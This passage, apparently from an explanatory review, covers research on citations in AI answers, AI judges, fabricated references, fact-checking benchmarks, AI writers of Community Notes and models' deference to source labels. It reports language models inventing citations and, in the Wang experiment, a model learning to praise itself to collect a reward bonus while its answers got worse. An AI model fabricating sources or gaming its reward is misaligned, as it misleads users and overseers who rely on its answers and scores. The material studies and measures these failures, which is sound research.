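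Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reached a different result with different voters. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. Their statistical model separates the number of citations from their diversity, which it measures as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Suppose an answer about the Marrow Lane footbridge cites the council's notice four times. It has four citations and a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four different sources once each also has four citations, but its diversity is 2. If it cites each of those four sources three times, it has twelve citations and its diversity is still 2.

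The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over its rival on one measure grew by one standard deviation and the other measures stayed fixed. Hou and colleagues had four AI judges vote on the same pairs of answers, shown in both orders.

| Voter | More diverse citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
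| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The researchers mildly preferred answers that drew on more sources and disliked answers that cited them repeatedly. A second, much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern, with larger effects.

This conflicts with Search Arena less than it seems to. Search Arena's citation count doesn't separate citing different sources from citing the same one repeatedly. An answer with more citations usually cites more sources, so the count's positive coefficient could partly reflect the same preference for diverse sources. Hou and colleagues also hold answer length fixed. Both answers in a SciArena pair draw on the same retrieved documents, so extra citations don't indicate extra research. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so an answer with more citations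 may have come from a system that had read more.

The voters differed too. SciArena's voters were researchers who had access to the cited papers and could recognize a padded reference list. Search Arena's voters had asked the questions themselves and could vote without opening the sources. We therefore can't safely conclude that people in general like or dislike citations. A developer who trains on votes should find out who cast them and whether the voters looked at the sources.

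### What AI judges react to in a citation

The four AI judges in Hou and colleagues' experiment were given the answers but not the sources. All four gave more weight to diversity than the researchers did, but they differed widely in how they scored the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, penalised extra citations almost four times as heavily as the researchers did. A model trained against Skywork-Critic would therefore learn to cite sparingly, while training against Gemma would not clearly push it to cite more or less often.

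Answers in the smaller dataset end with numbered reference lists, which help show what the judges were responding to. In some answers, a citation number in the text had no matching entry in the list, or a listed entry was never cited. Human voters penalised these mismatches by about 10 points per standard deviation. The AI judges applied no comparable penalty, although anyone can spot the mismatches from the answer alone.

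Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or altering the years of publication lowered support for the answer by 6 to 20 points, depending on the judge and the kind of damage, so citations do affect the judgments. But a wrong year in the past lowered support more than a year in the future, which is impossible for a published paper. Shuffling the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links, lowered support by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

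Shuffled addresses do the most harm to a reader who wants to check a claim. If the link for the council's closure notice leads to the river agency's page, the reader may conclude that the notice doesn't exist. The judges could not open the links, so most had no good way to detect this. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents, which would help, though a judge could still misread a page on the right topic.

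### Whether training teaches models to invent citations

A language model can write a plausible reference whether or not the work exists. If training rewards answers for looking well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could learn to make them up. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to track. The usual alternative explanation for fake references is that the model does not know the right one and produces the nearest thing it can. Naboulsi (2026) tested the reward hacking explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

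The test has 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but obscure works, and 100 concern works that do not exist and so have no correct citation. In all three fields, a work counted as obscure if between 2 and 49 later works had cited it. To keep real works out of the nonexistent group, Naboulsi rejected any candidate whose title or meaning was close to that of an entry in any of four databases.

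The obscure works are there to separate the two explanations. A model that never learned about an obscure paper can't supply the reference, just as it can't supply one for a paper that doesn't exist. If ignorance were the whole cause, the model should behave about the same way in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that training would raise the rate of invented references most steeply for obscure works, where a real answer exists and the incentive to guess is strongest.

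The main analysis used twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). They belong to three families with downloadable weights, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family includes a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three versions from post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate example answers, preference optimisation then moves it toward answers that people or judges prefer, and further training produces the final release.

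Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question. Another requested at least two academic citations. A third requested an equally long answer but did not mention sources, and the fourth said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was invented, and an answer with no citations counted as honest.

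### How a request for citations changed the answers

Post-trained models invented sources far more often when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a base and a post-trained version of Qwen2.5 72B, and repeated the analysis on all fifteen. The table gives the estimated share of answers with an invented citation.

| Models | Question alone | Request for citations | Change in points |
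|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first twelve checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, first twelve checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen checkpoints | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen checkpoints | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The study's main result is the gap between the two changes, which was 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints (39.5 − (−8.3)) and 41.5 points on fifteen. On twelve checkpoints, the gap was above 42 points in each of the three fields.

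The low rates for base models aren't evidence that these models are more honest, because they seldom cite anything. When asked for citations, the original three mostly stopped citing. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B, however, invented citations in 47.8% of answers to the plain question and 71.7% when asked for sources, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi does not know why. The firm result is therefore the rise in post-trained models.

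Asking for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. The prompt for a long answer without sources tested this. On twelve checkpoints, post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of answers to that prompt, compared with 74% when asked for citations. Length accounts for part of the rise, but a gap of 28 points remains.

The number of citations explains some, but not all, of that gap. Across all twelve checkpoints, the request raised the average from 0.87 citations per answer to 1.48, and each extra citation is another chance to invent one. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being false, 40% of answers with one citation would contain a false one, compared with 64% of answers with two. On fifteen checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of invention 6.75 times as much for post-trained models as for base models. When Naboulsi held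 the number of citations fixed, this factor fell to 2.28.

### The prediction that failed

For obscure works, post-training raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. But the share rose about as steeply for well-known works, where Naboulsi had predicted a smaller increase. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it had registered, so not finding one was weak evidence against it. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The larger increase for obscure works that Naboulsi expected from reward hacking probably isn't there, at least not at the registered size.

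The timing also fits the theory poorly. Most of the increase was present after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and no reward model scores its output. Later preference optimisation added less. The example answers may have taught the models to supply references, whether or not they had learned any relevant ones.

Naboulsi did find that a careless reward would favour the behaviour. A simple scoring model used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and had no information about whether the sources existed. It rated the final OLMo 2 release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52% and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the preference came mostly from citation count. This is evidence of what such a reward would encourage, but it does not establish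 that anyone used one to train these models.

Another experiment applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of one of the smaller models as it wrote references. Given one invented citation and one real one, the classifier could tell which was invented 89% of the time. A classifier for true and false statements in general did no better than chance on the same citations. A future verifier might use such internal signals as a warning, but they don't show that the model knows a reference is false.

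### How reliable the fabrication counts are

It is hard to prove that a publication does not exist, and Naboulsi's verifier made mistakes. A program first looked for each citation in five databases. On a sample of 50 citations, the program alone agreed with Naboulsi's labels 46% of the time. Adding a judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%. But 88% of the sampled works were real, so a judge that called everything real would have scored 88%.

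On a harder sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more invented ones, accuracy was about 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the program and declared a work real, and in 48 of the 60 where it declared a work fabricated. Its typical error was to reject a real source it had failed to find, so the fabrication rates may be somewhat too high.

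The error could go the other way for legal citations. The judge had no access to the case-law database that the program used, and a single search may confirm that a case exists without confirming the volume and page. Medical works were often behind paywalls, so in both fields the verdict depended partly on which sources the judge could access.

Drift in the judge's verdicts also affects the size of the results. Partway through the work, the judge began to call 49% of citations fabricated instead of 37%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed, and the rate never returned to its earlier level. Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected the comparison between stages of training. For the comparison between prompts, one test showed no significant effect, but another showed one, mainly for the prompt that permitted uncertainty.

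The other problem was the rule that the program's "real" verdicts did not need review. In the harder sample, only 12 of 20 such verdicts were right, so Naboulsi had the judge review 6,852 more citations. Under the original rule, the gap of 47.8 points would be 33.5, and the gap between the prompt for citations and the prompt for length would be 13 points instead of 28. Both would still be substantial. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

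Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Post-trained models follow instructions better, and a model that obeys a request for two citations but cannot look anything up will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. The prompt for length cannot rule this out. The study also covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, without a search tool. Search may not remove the problem entirely, since Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found false or unsupported material in 17–33% of answers from legal research tools that did search for cases.

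No document supports the bridge keeper's account of 3 March. If a developer demands two citations for every claim, a model with only the keeper's words to go on has to disobey, drop the claim or invent a source. Because DR Tulu checks identifiers, inventing a source is the worst of these choices, though it would be the best under a reward that only counted citations. When told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, models included at least one citation in only 32% of answers, compared with 68% when given the question alone.

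### When a reward pays for unchecked assurances

To prove that a reward causes invention, someone would have to change the reward during training and watch what the model does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a different kind of unsupported assurance, an answer's praise of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on this reward:

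reward = score against the rubric + 0.5 × (1 if the answer praises itself, otherwise 0)

One judge gave the rubric score and another looked for self-praise, which earned a bonus. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model stopped improving its answers and started collecting the bonus. On instruction-following tasks, this happened at about step 478. From then on, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

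Training with the bonus left the models worse than they were before training. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7. It scored 33.3 after training without the bonus and 23.7 after training with it. In a parallel experiment on health questions, the original model scored 42.8, the model trained without the bonus 47.4 and the model trained with it 36.1.

On the instruction-following tasks, self-praise took longer to spread than two other habits the researchers rewarded, using a preferred format and using certain words. Early in training, answers containing self-praise were less likely than others to be good, so the rubric score discouraged it. If that explains the delay, a model would probably discover a bonus for unchecked citations sooner than one for self-praise, because good answers often contain citations.

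The experiment is limited because Wang and colleagues built the bias into the reward themselves, giving the bonus every time the second judge detected self-praise. An ordinary judge might favour self-praise only slightly or only in some answers. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier training runs in which models took up self-praise without a deliberate bonus, so the weakness is not purely artificial. Self-praise also differs from a claim of support such as "the keeper confirmed this by telephone", which may be true.

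## What happens to true claims that have no retrievable document

If a fact-checker searches for the Marrow Lane closure and finds nothing, the usual verdict is "not enough information". This verdict leaves the claim open, but many organisations and scoring rules count it against the claim. Some fact-checkers return it even when they have the evidence.

### "Not enough information" and "false"

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used benchmark of 185,445 claims that people wrote by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They used the last label if nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, so a claim could get it even if newspapers had widely reported the event it described.

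*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators could search the web for evidence. The label "not enough evidence" applies if the evidence leaves some part of a claim neither supported nor refuted. A separate label covers conflicting evidence and claims that are true but misleading.

The two benchmarks have different rules for the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes the singer as Colombian, but a person can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow "refuted" because so much information about Shakira is available that any connection to Canada would almost certainly have turned up.

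They do not extend this reasoning to every claim. One claim in their data is that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator who finds no earlier curfew should still choose "not enough evidence", since records of one may not be online. The same label applies to a claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown, because the official channels did not publish in English and the annotator could have missed a real announcement. For a false claim about new banknotes, an annotator confirmed that the Reserve Bank of India posts all its official communications on its website, then searched there. Finding no announcement on that site is good evidence that the bank never made one.

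### What an empty search proves

The likelihood ratio shows why these cases differ. Let d₁ be the probability that a search finds a supporting document if the claim is true. Let d₀ be the probability that it finds one if the claim is false, perhaps because a clerk posted a notice for the wrong bridge. The search then finds nothing with probability 1 − d₁ if the claim is true and 1 − d₀ if it is false:

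likelihood ratio of finding nothing = (1 − d₁) ÷ (1 − d₀)

The table starts from even odds and sets d₀ at 0.05.

| d₁ | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Probability of the claim after finding nothing | Probability after finding a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.345 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.486 | 0.667 |

An empty search counts against a claim whenever a search is more likely to find a supporting document if the claim is true (probability d₁) than if it is false (probability d₀). The effect is strong for a claim about Shakira, where d₁ might be 0.9 or more, and slight for a claim about a small footbridge, where d₁ might be 0.1.

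A document found for the footbridge also looks like weaker evidence in the table, but only because the table uses the same d₀ in every row. People rarely post false notices about small footbridges, so d₀ is probably lower there too. If d₁ is 0.1 and d₀ is 0.005, finding a document raises the probability to 0.95, while finding nothing lowers it only to 0.475. A document can therefore be strong evidence for a claim about an obscure subject, even though its absence is very weak evidence against the claim.

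It helps to split d₁ into the steps that have to succeed:

d₁ = P(someone wrote it down) × P(the program finds and can read the page) × P(the judge recognises the support)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the council posts notices for 60% of such closures, the program can find and read half of them, and the judge recognises support in 80% of the notices it reads. Then d₁ is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, and an empty search lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 44%.

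Repeated searches add less evidence than independent ones would, because they all fail together if nobody wrote a notice. Ten independent empty searches would bring the claim's probability down to about 10%. But even if repeated searching overcame every problem of access and every mistake by the judge, d₁ would rise only to 0.6, and finding nothing would leave the claim's probability at 30%. To lower it further, the verifier needs another kind of evidence, such as a call to the bridge keeper.

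An unreliable judge also makes an empty search weaker evidence that a claim is false. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of the supported claims in the comparison of citation judges described earlier. With that judge, d₁ could not exceed 0.53 even if every true claim had a supporting page and the program found every page. If d₀ were 0.05, a claim with a 50% chance of being true before the search would still have at least about a 33% chance after the program failed to find support.

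### Where the verdict counts as a failure

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted if they find no evidence for it. The researchers told their own annotators to relabel such claims "not enough evidence". Marking a claim as refuted for lack of evidence is reasonable when a document would almost certainly be retrievable if the claim were true. This is the case for an official announcement by a central bank, but not for the closure of a small footbridge.

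Citation judges with only two labels do something similar, because they have no way to record that a claim is still open.

One unverifiable part can leave a whole claim unverified. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, a claim with one supported part and one undecided part gets "not enough evidence" as a whole. Suppose a sentence reports the Marrow Lane closure and the reason for it, but the council's notice confirms only the closure. A checker that had not split the sentence would report that it could not verify the claim.

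The benchmarks also give developers little reason to get the "not enough evidence" verdict right. In AVeriTeC's test set, only 6.2% of the claims have that label and 62% are refuted, mainly because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. A system that finds no evidence could often raise its accuracy by guessing "refuted". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

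FEVER requires evidence for "supported" and "refuted" but none for "not enough information", so claims with that last label come with no text to train on. For their baseline system, Thorne and colleagues paired these claims with either a random sentence from Wikipedia or one from the page closest in topic. A model trained on random sentences may learn to answer "not enough information" when a text is off topic. It isn't trained to judge whether a search was thorough enough for finding nothing to be informative.

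### Which claims leave few documents

Claims are less likely to have a findable document if they concern events before the web, small places, or official announcements in a language the verifier doesn't search. The Kenyan and Indian cases show the direction of this effect, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not measure its size by language or country. Their claims come from around the world, but every fact-checking article they used is in English.

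In a sample of 20 claims, Google results for the claim and for questions written by a language model contained useful evidence in 9 cases. Searching with the annotators' own questions would have found it in 16, so for seven claims the evidence was online but the system's questions missed it. The sample is tiny, and today's search agents probably write better queries. However, professional fact-checkers had already investigated all these claims, and nobody has done that for a typical claim about a footbridge.

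The figures also aren't direct estimates of d₁, because most of the claims were false and the useful evidence often refuted them. FEVER's figures can be similarly misleading. Its annotators recorded only 72% of the evidence that more thorough annotators found, but most of the missing evidence was for claims with too much evidence to list. For example, one of the more thorough annotators added 34 sentences for "Akshay Kumar is an actor".

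Even a large archive can lack the right pages. AVeriTeC includes a collection of saved web documents for each claim. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages and found that the collection held every cited page for 39 of them and at least one for 66. Their standard search gave the judge all the cited pages for only 6 claims. Other pages may contain the same facts, and the system still correctly judged 23 of the 60 claims with a cited page missing from the collection. But a verifier that uses such an archive should not treat an empty result as strong evidence that a claim is false.

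AVeriTeC leaves out much of the evidence that never becomes a document. It excludes claims that depend on the analysis or origin of an image, recording or video. Annotators also had to give a web address for each answer and could not cite the fact-checking article they were working from. The ban on citing that article prevents a system from copying the answer, but it also excludes anything the fact-checkers learned from interviews and published only there.

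### Verdicts of "not enough information" with the evidence at hand

An automated fact-checker can fail to credit a true claim even after finding the right document. To isolate such errors, Pavlíček and colleagues tested one on 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from a harder version called FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. In the main test, the system searched small stores that held only the annotators' evidence, so the judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

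After the judge answered, a program applied four rules. If a verdict broke one, the program replaced it with "not enough information". The table shows how often the replacement removed a correct verdict or produced one. In the remaining cases, the verdict was wrong both before and after.

| Rule | What the program requires | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdicts lost | Correct verdicts gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
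| Stance | For "supported" or "refuted", the judge has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the judge has reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | The verdict is "conflicting evidence" if, and only if, the judge has marked passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution | For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", a second model call confirms that the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time | 10 | 7 | 1 |

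The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" that the benchmark had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It reached no verdict in 15 of these cases, and the rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. A developer who saw only the final labels might have tried to improve the search, which would not have helped with any of the 33.

The attribution check did the most damage. The program ran it whenever a claim contained a reporting word, even if the claim didn't report anyone's words. For example, the program ran it on a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because "states" can be a verb. Another claim was that Wisconsin's Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by 11 March 2020. A passage stated that the county had no confirmed cases on that date, and the judge correctly answered "refuted", but the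 check withheld the verdict.

When a claim does report speech, it is sensible to check whether the person said it, but this check is too strict because it counts only an explicit denial as refutation. The AVeriTeC guidelines let annotators reject a quotation if the person's other statements are easy to find and this one isn't, which is a fair inference when d₁ is high. The check's outcome also depends on wording. It would be triggered by "The bridge keeper said that flooding closed the bridge" but not by "flooding closed the bridge", even if the same interview supported both.

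In five of the 18 cases, the judge contradicted itself. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge read that the holiday honours those contributions and concluded that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". The stance rule detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". The program would have been right in all five cases if it had taken the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages.

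The 15 claims that the judge left open are harder to call mistakes. In four, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge still left the claim open; its stated reason was that this didn't show whether the event had happened. In another four, it failed to take a further step, such as dividing two figures to check a percentage. It also left open whether a science-fiction film was a horror film, although the annotators had concluded that it was not. Pavlíček and colleagues used the AI model Claude to sort these cases, and they treat the categories as exploratory. They interpret the results as showing that the judge required stronger proof than the annotators did, which seems right for the film but less so for the percentages.

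Rules that demand an explicit passage reduced accuracy on AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims, from 71% to 65%. A system that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 66%. The rules made almost no difference on the two Wikipedia benchmarks. Real-world claims are more often about what somebody said, and checking them more often takes an inference, so the rules reduce accuracy most on these claims.

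These figures come from one small model, tested on claims that the researchers had also used while developing the system. On a second run with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. A larger model may not solve the problem. Ten judges from eight model families read the same sets of passages, and each gave "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave that verdict least often, 17 times, compared with 37 for the 27-billion-parameter version and 28 for the 122-billion-parameter version. The researchers did not check whether the passages were complete, so some of these verdicts may have been justified.

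The opposite error appeared when the system searched all of Wikipedia. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough information", it had classified 49 correctly with the small stores. With the full encyclopedia, it classified only 14 correctly and called nearly all the rest "supported" or "refuted". The small stores had often held nothing on a claim's subject, but Wikipedia usually has a page on it, and the judge seems to have treated related text as decisive, much as citation judges accept pages that share a claim's topic. The original annotators may have missed evidence, so some of the new verdicts could be right, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check.

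### Why Community Notes require a link

On X, raters never see a correction that lacks a link. X's instructions for developers of AI note writers limit a Community Note to 280 characters and require a source URL in the text. X introduced the source requirement for human contributors in October 2023, early in the Israel–Hamas war, after *Wired* reported that some contributors feared the programme was being manipulated. Engadget's *X now requires community fact checks to include sources* (2023) quotes X as saying that notes with sources were much more likely to be rated "Helpful" and were easier for readers and raters to verify.

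The second reason is stronger. Raters may prefer notes with links whether or not the links support them, as Search Arena's voters seemed to with AI answers. But a rater who doubts a stranger's note can open the link, and has nothing to check if an anonymous account just says "I was there." X conceded that the rule would exclude some good notes, such as those that only point out a detail in the post or its picture, but judged these uncommon. htxt, a South African technology site, reports that X exempted notes explaining why a post needs no added context.

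Meta has a similar rule for its own Community Notes. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), each note must have exactly one link. A correction that depends on two documents, such as one for a birth date and another for a release date, therefore can't cite both.

The rule on X requires a web address but, like Wikipedia's demand for published sources, doesn't require any particular kind of written record. Engadget found no guidelines on which types of source contributors could cite. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Kangur and colleagues (2024) in which 55% of the links went to news sites, 18% to research, 9% to social media and 1.2% to fact-checkers. A note can link to the bridge keeper's post on X saying "I locked the gate at six", but a contributor who hears the keeper say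 the same thing at the gate can't use it as a source.

### AI writers and the wait for a republished source

AI systems now write most of the notes that readers of X see. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI writer alone was proposing 41% of notes. DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman (2026), in *Briefing*, found that in September the six accounts running that writer produced more than 90% of the notes by AI and 55% of all notes rated "Helpful", which are the notes that X publishes.

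These writers can cite only what they can retrieve. Many official sites block DiResta's election bot, so it often can't correct a false rumour until someone republishes what an official has already said. DiResta also points out that officials are too busy on election day to update a website each time somebody posts a suspicious video, so at first there may be no page to retrieve.

Deliberately publishing the facts can raise d₁. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which was in touch with local election officials, ran a "Rumor Control" website that quickly answered viral allegations. A bot that could read such a site would have a source to cite for many election rumours, and failing to find one would carry more weight.

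Access also differs between AI writers. X is one of the most cited sources in Community Notes, because the explanation for a misleading post is often in another post. X's writer can search X and open its posts, images and videos. An outsider has to pay for that access, either to X's data or to Grok, X's AI model. If the election official explains the incident in a post on X, X's writer can cite it within minutes, while a bot without paid access finds nothing and has to treat the rumour as unresolved.

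X's writer may decline to propose a note if it can't find sufficient sources or finds that the post needs no correction. If it first looked at the post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, by which time users may have suggested sources. Retrying helps with breaking news, where d₁ starts near zero and rises as people write about the event. A grader that scores an answer only once during training can't use sources that appear later.

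People still cover events that the AI writers miss. In June, 30% of the posts with a "Helpful" note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on topics that move fast or need nuanced knowledge. This may be because people can draw on sources the programs can't reach, though the paper doesn't break down the reasons.

For posts with pictures or video, X's writer checks more than whether links load. A model also compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked pages. If a note says that a photograph is old, the linked page must contain exactly the same photograph. This guards against citations that are merely on topic, but it also blocks a correct note if the original photograph is in a newspaper archive that isn't online.

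Readers may never see a note, even if it cites a good source. During the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed this, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI systems proposed notes, but none won enough agreement from raters with different views. Across the programme, 88% of notes never collect enough ratings for a decision. X's writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June and submitted roughly 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated "Helpful".

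A reader who sees no note on a post should conclude very little about whether the post is misleading. Suppose 10% of misleading posts and 1% of accurate ones get a visible note. The absence of a note then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.91 for the post being misleading, so a reader who began at 50% should still put the probability at about 48%.

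## How the type and identity of a source change a verdict

The sources a verifier finds may disagree. Suppose the council's website gives 3 March as the date the Marrow Lane footbridge closed, and a social media user gives 4 March. A verifier that cannot check the date itself can rely on little except who made each claim. Councils may well be right about bridges more often than anonymous users, so a verifier that favours the council is not necessarily biased. Several experiments measure how much a source's type or name changes a model's verdict, but only some can show whether the change is the right size.

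### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models with downloadable weights 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in a single value. One might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose between the two values, and because the entities were invented, it could not rely on facts learned in training.

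The sources were invented too. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers with typical American titles, people with common American names, and social media users with random usernames. The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Here A is the value in the first source's table. The researchers averaged the preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position. If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a registry supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference is 20 points. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 7:3, so the model has treated the two labels together as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

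All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both governments and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just reacting to a large number. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

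Some of this ranking could be warranted, since a civil registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than a random user. The researchers matched the agencies to the type of entity, so the government source was often the body that would keep the relevant records. The individuals were identified only by name, with no indication of how they knew the information. We can therefore infer little from the ranking about how a model would treat the bridge keeper, who locked the gate and is better placed to know about it than most newspapers.

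The invented sources have no track record, so the design cannot show whether the preferences are too strong or too weak. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is correct in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that outside interests can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

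A model's stated trust in sources does not reliably predict its verdicts. The researchers asked 13 models directly which sources they trusted, using 15 contrasts between sources, for 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139 of these, the stated preference went the same way as the model's choices but was stronger, and in 38 it went the opposite way. Models also rarely declined to choose. When the prompt named no sources and offered "Can't be answered" as an option, eight of the 13 gave that option less than 10% of the probability, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

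In a side experiment, the two sources were labeled "User" and "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to side with the assistant and larger ones with the user, except for the Gemma models, which always sided with the user. A small judge overseeing a larger model might therefore give too much weight to an AI system's claims, though labels alone are weak evidence for that.

### Authority against a known answer

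When the right answer is known, an experiment can show that a source has too much influence. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested one model on questions it got wrong only 0.9% of the time. The researchers then added a note in favour of a wrong answer and varied who had signed it. The error rate was about 10 percentage points higher when the signer was the session's organiser or a named professor of the subject than when it was another participant. When the note also gave a false rationale, the difference was about 25 points.

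The tone of the note mattered at least as much. Assertive wording added 16 points to the error rate without a rationale and 27 with one. A hedged note from a participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate to 6.6%, while an assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%. The organiser's note raised it to 90.0% when it came before the question and included a false rationale.

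A model that is right 99.1% of the time has odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of its own answer. A professor's opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's, but on an average question a note would need a likelihood ratio above 110 to justify switching, and few people are that reliable. The model may have been less confident on some questions, so a few switches could be reasonable, but switching on half the questions is not.

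The error rate varied by less than two points depending on which authority signed the note. This suggests that the model responded to authority in general rather than to knowledge of the subject, although an organiser might have the answer key. The experiment covered only one model and one language.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

The ranking of sources in *Whose Facts Win?* changed easily. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

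| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table, credited to both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |

The first two presentations contain the same information, so the difference in results comes from the layout. If the two users had made separate observations, their agreement would deserve some weight, but the same weight in either layout. The third presentation provides no more evidence than a single table, because a second copy of a post is equally likely whether the post is true or false. Yet in both cases with a repeated table, every model ended up favouring social media over the government. This is one bias that the design can identify as a mistake even when the sources' reliability is unknown.

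A verifier that searches the web can make this mistake whenever its results contain several copies of one post. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and kept one frozen as the "teacher". They trained the other, the "student", to match the probabilities that the teacher gave when nothing was repeated:

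loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on prompt with a repeated table)

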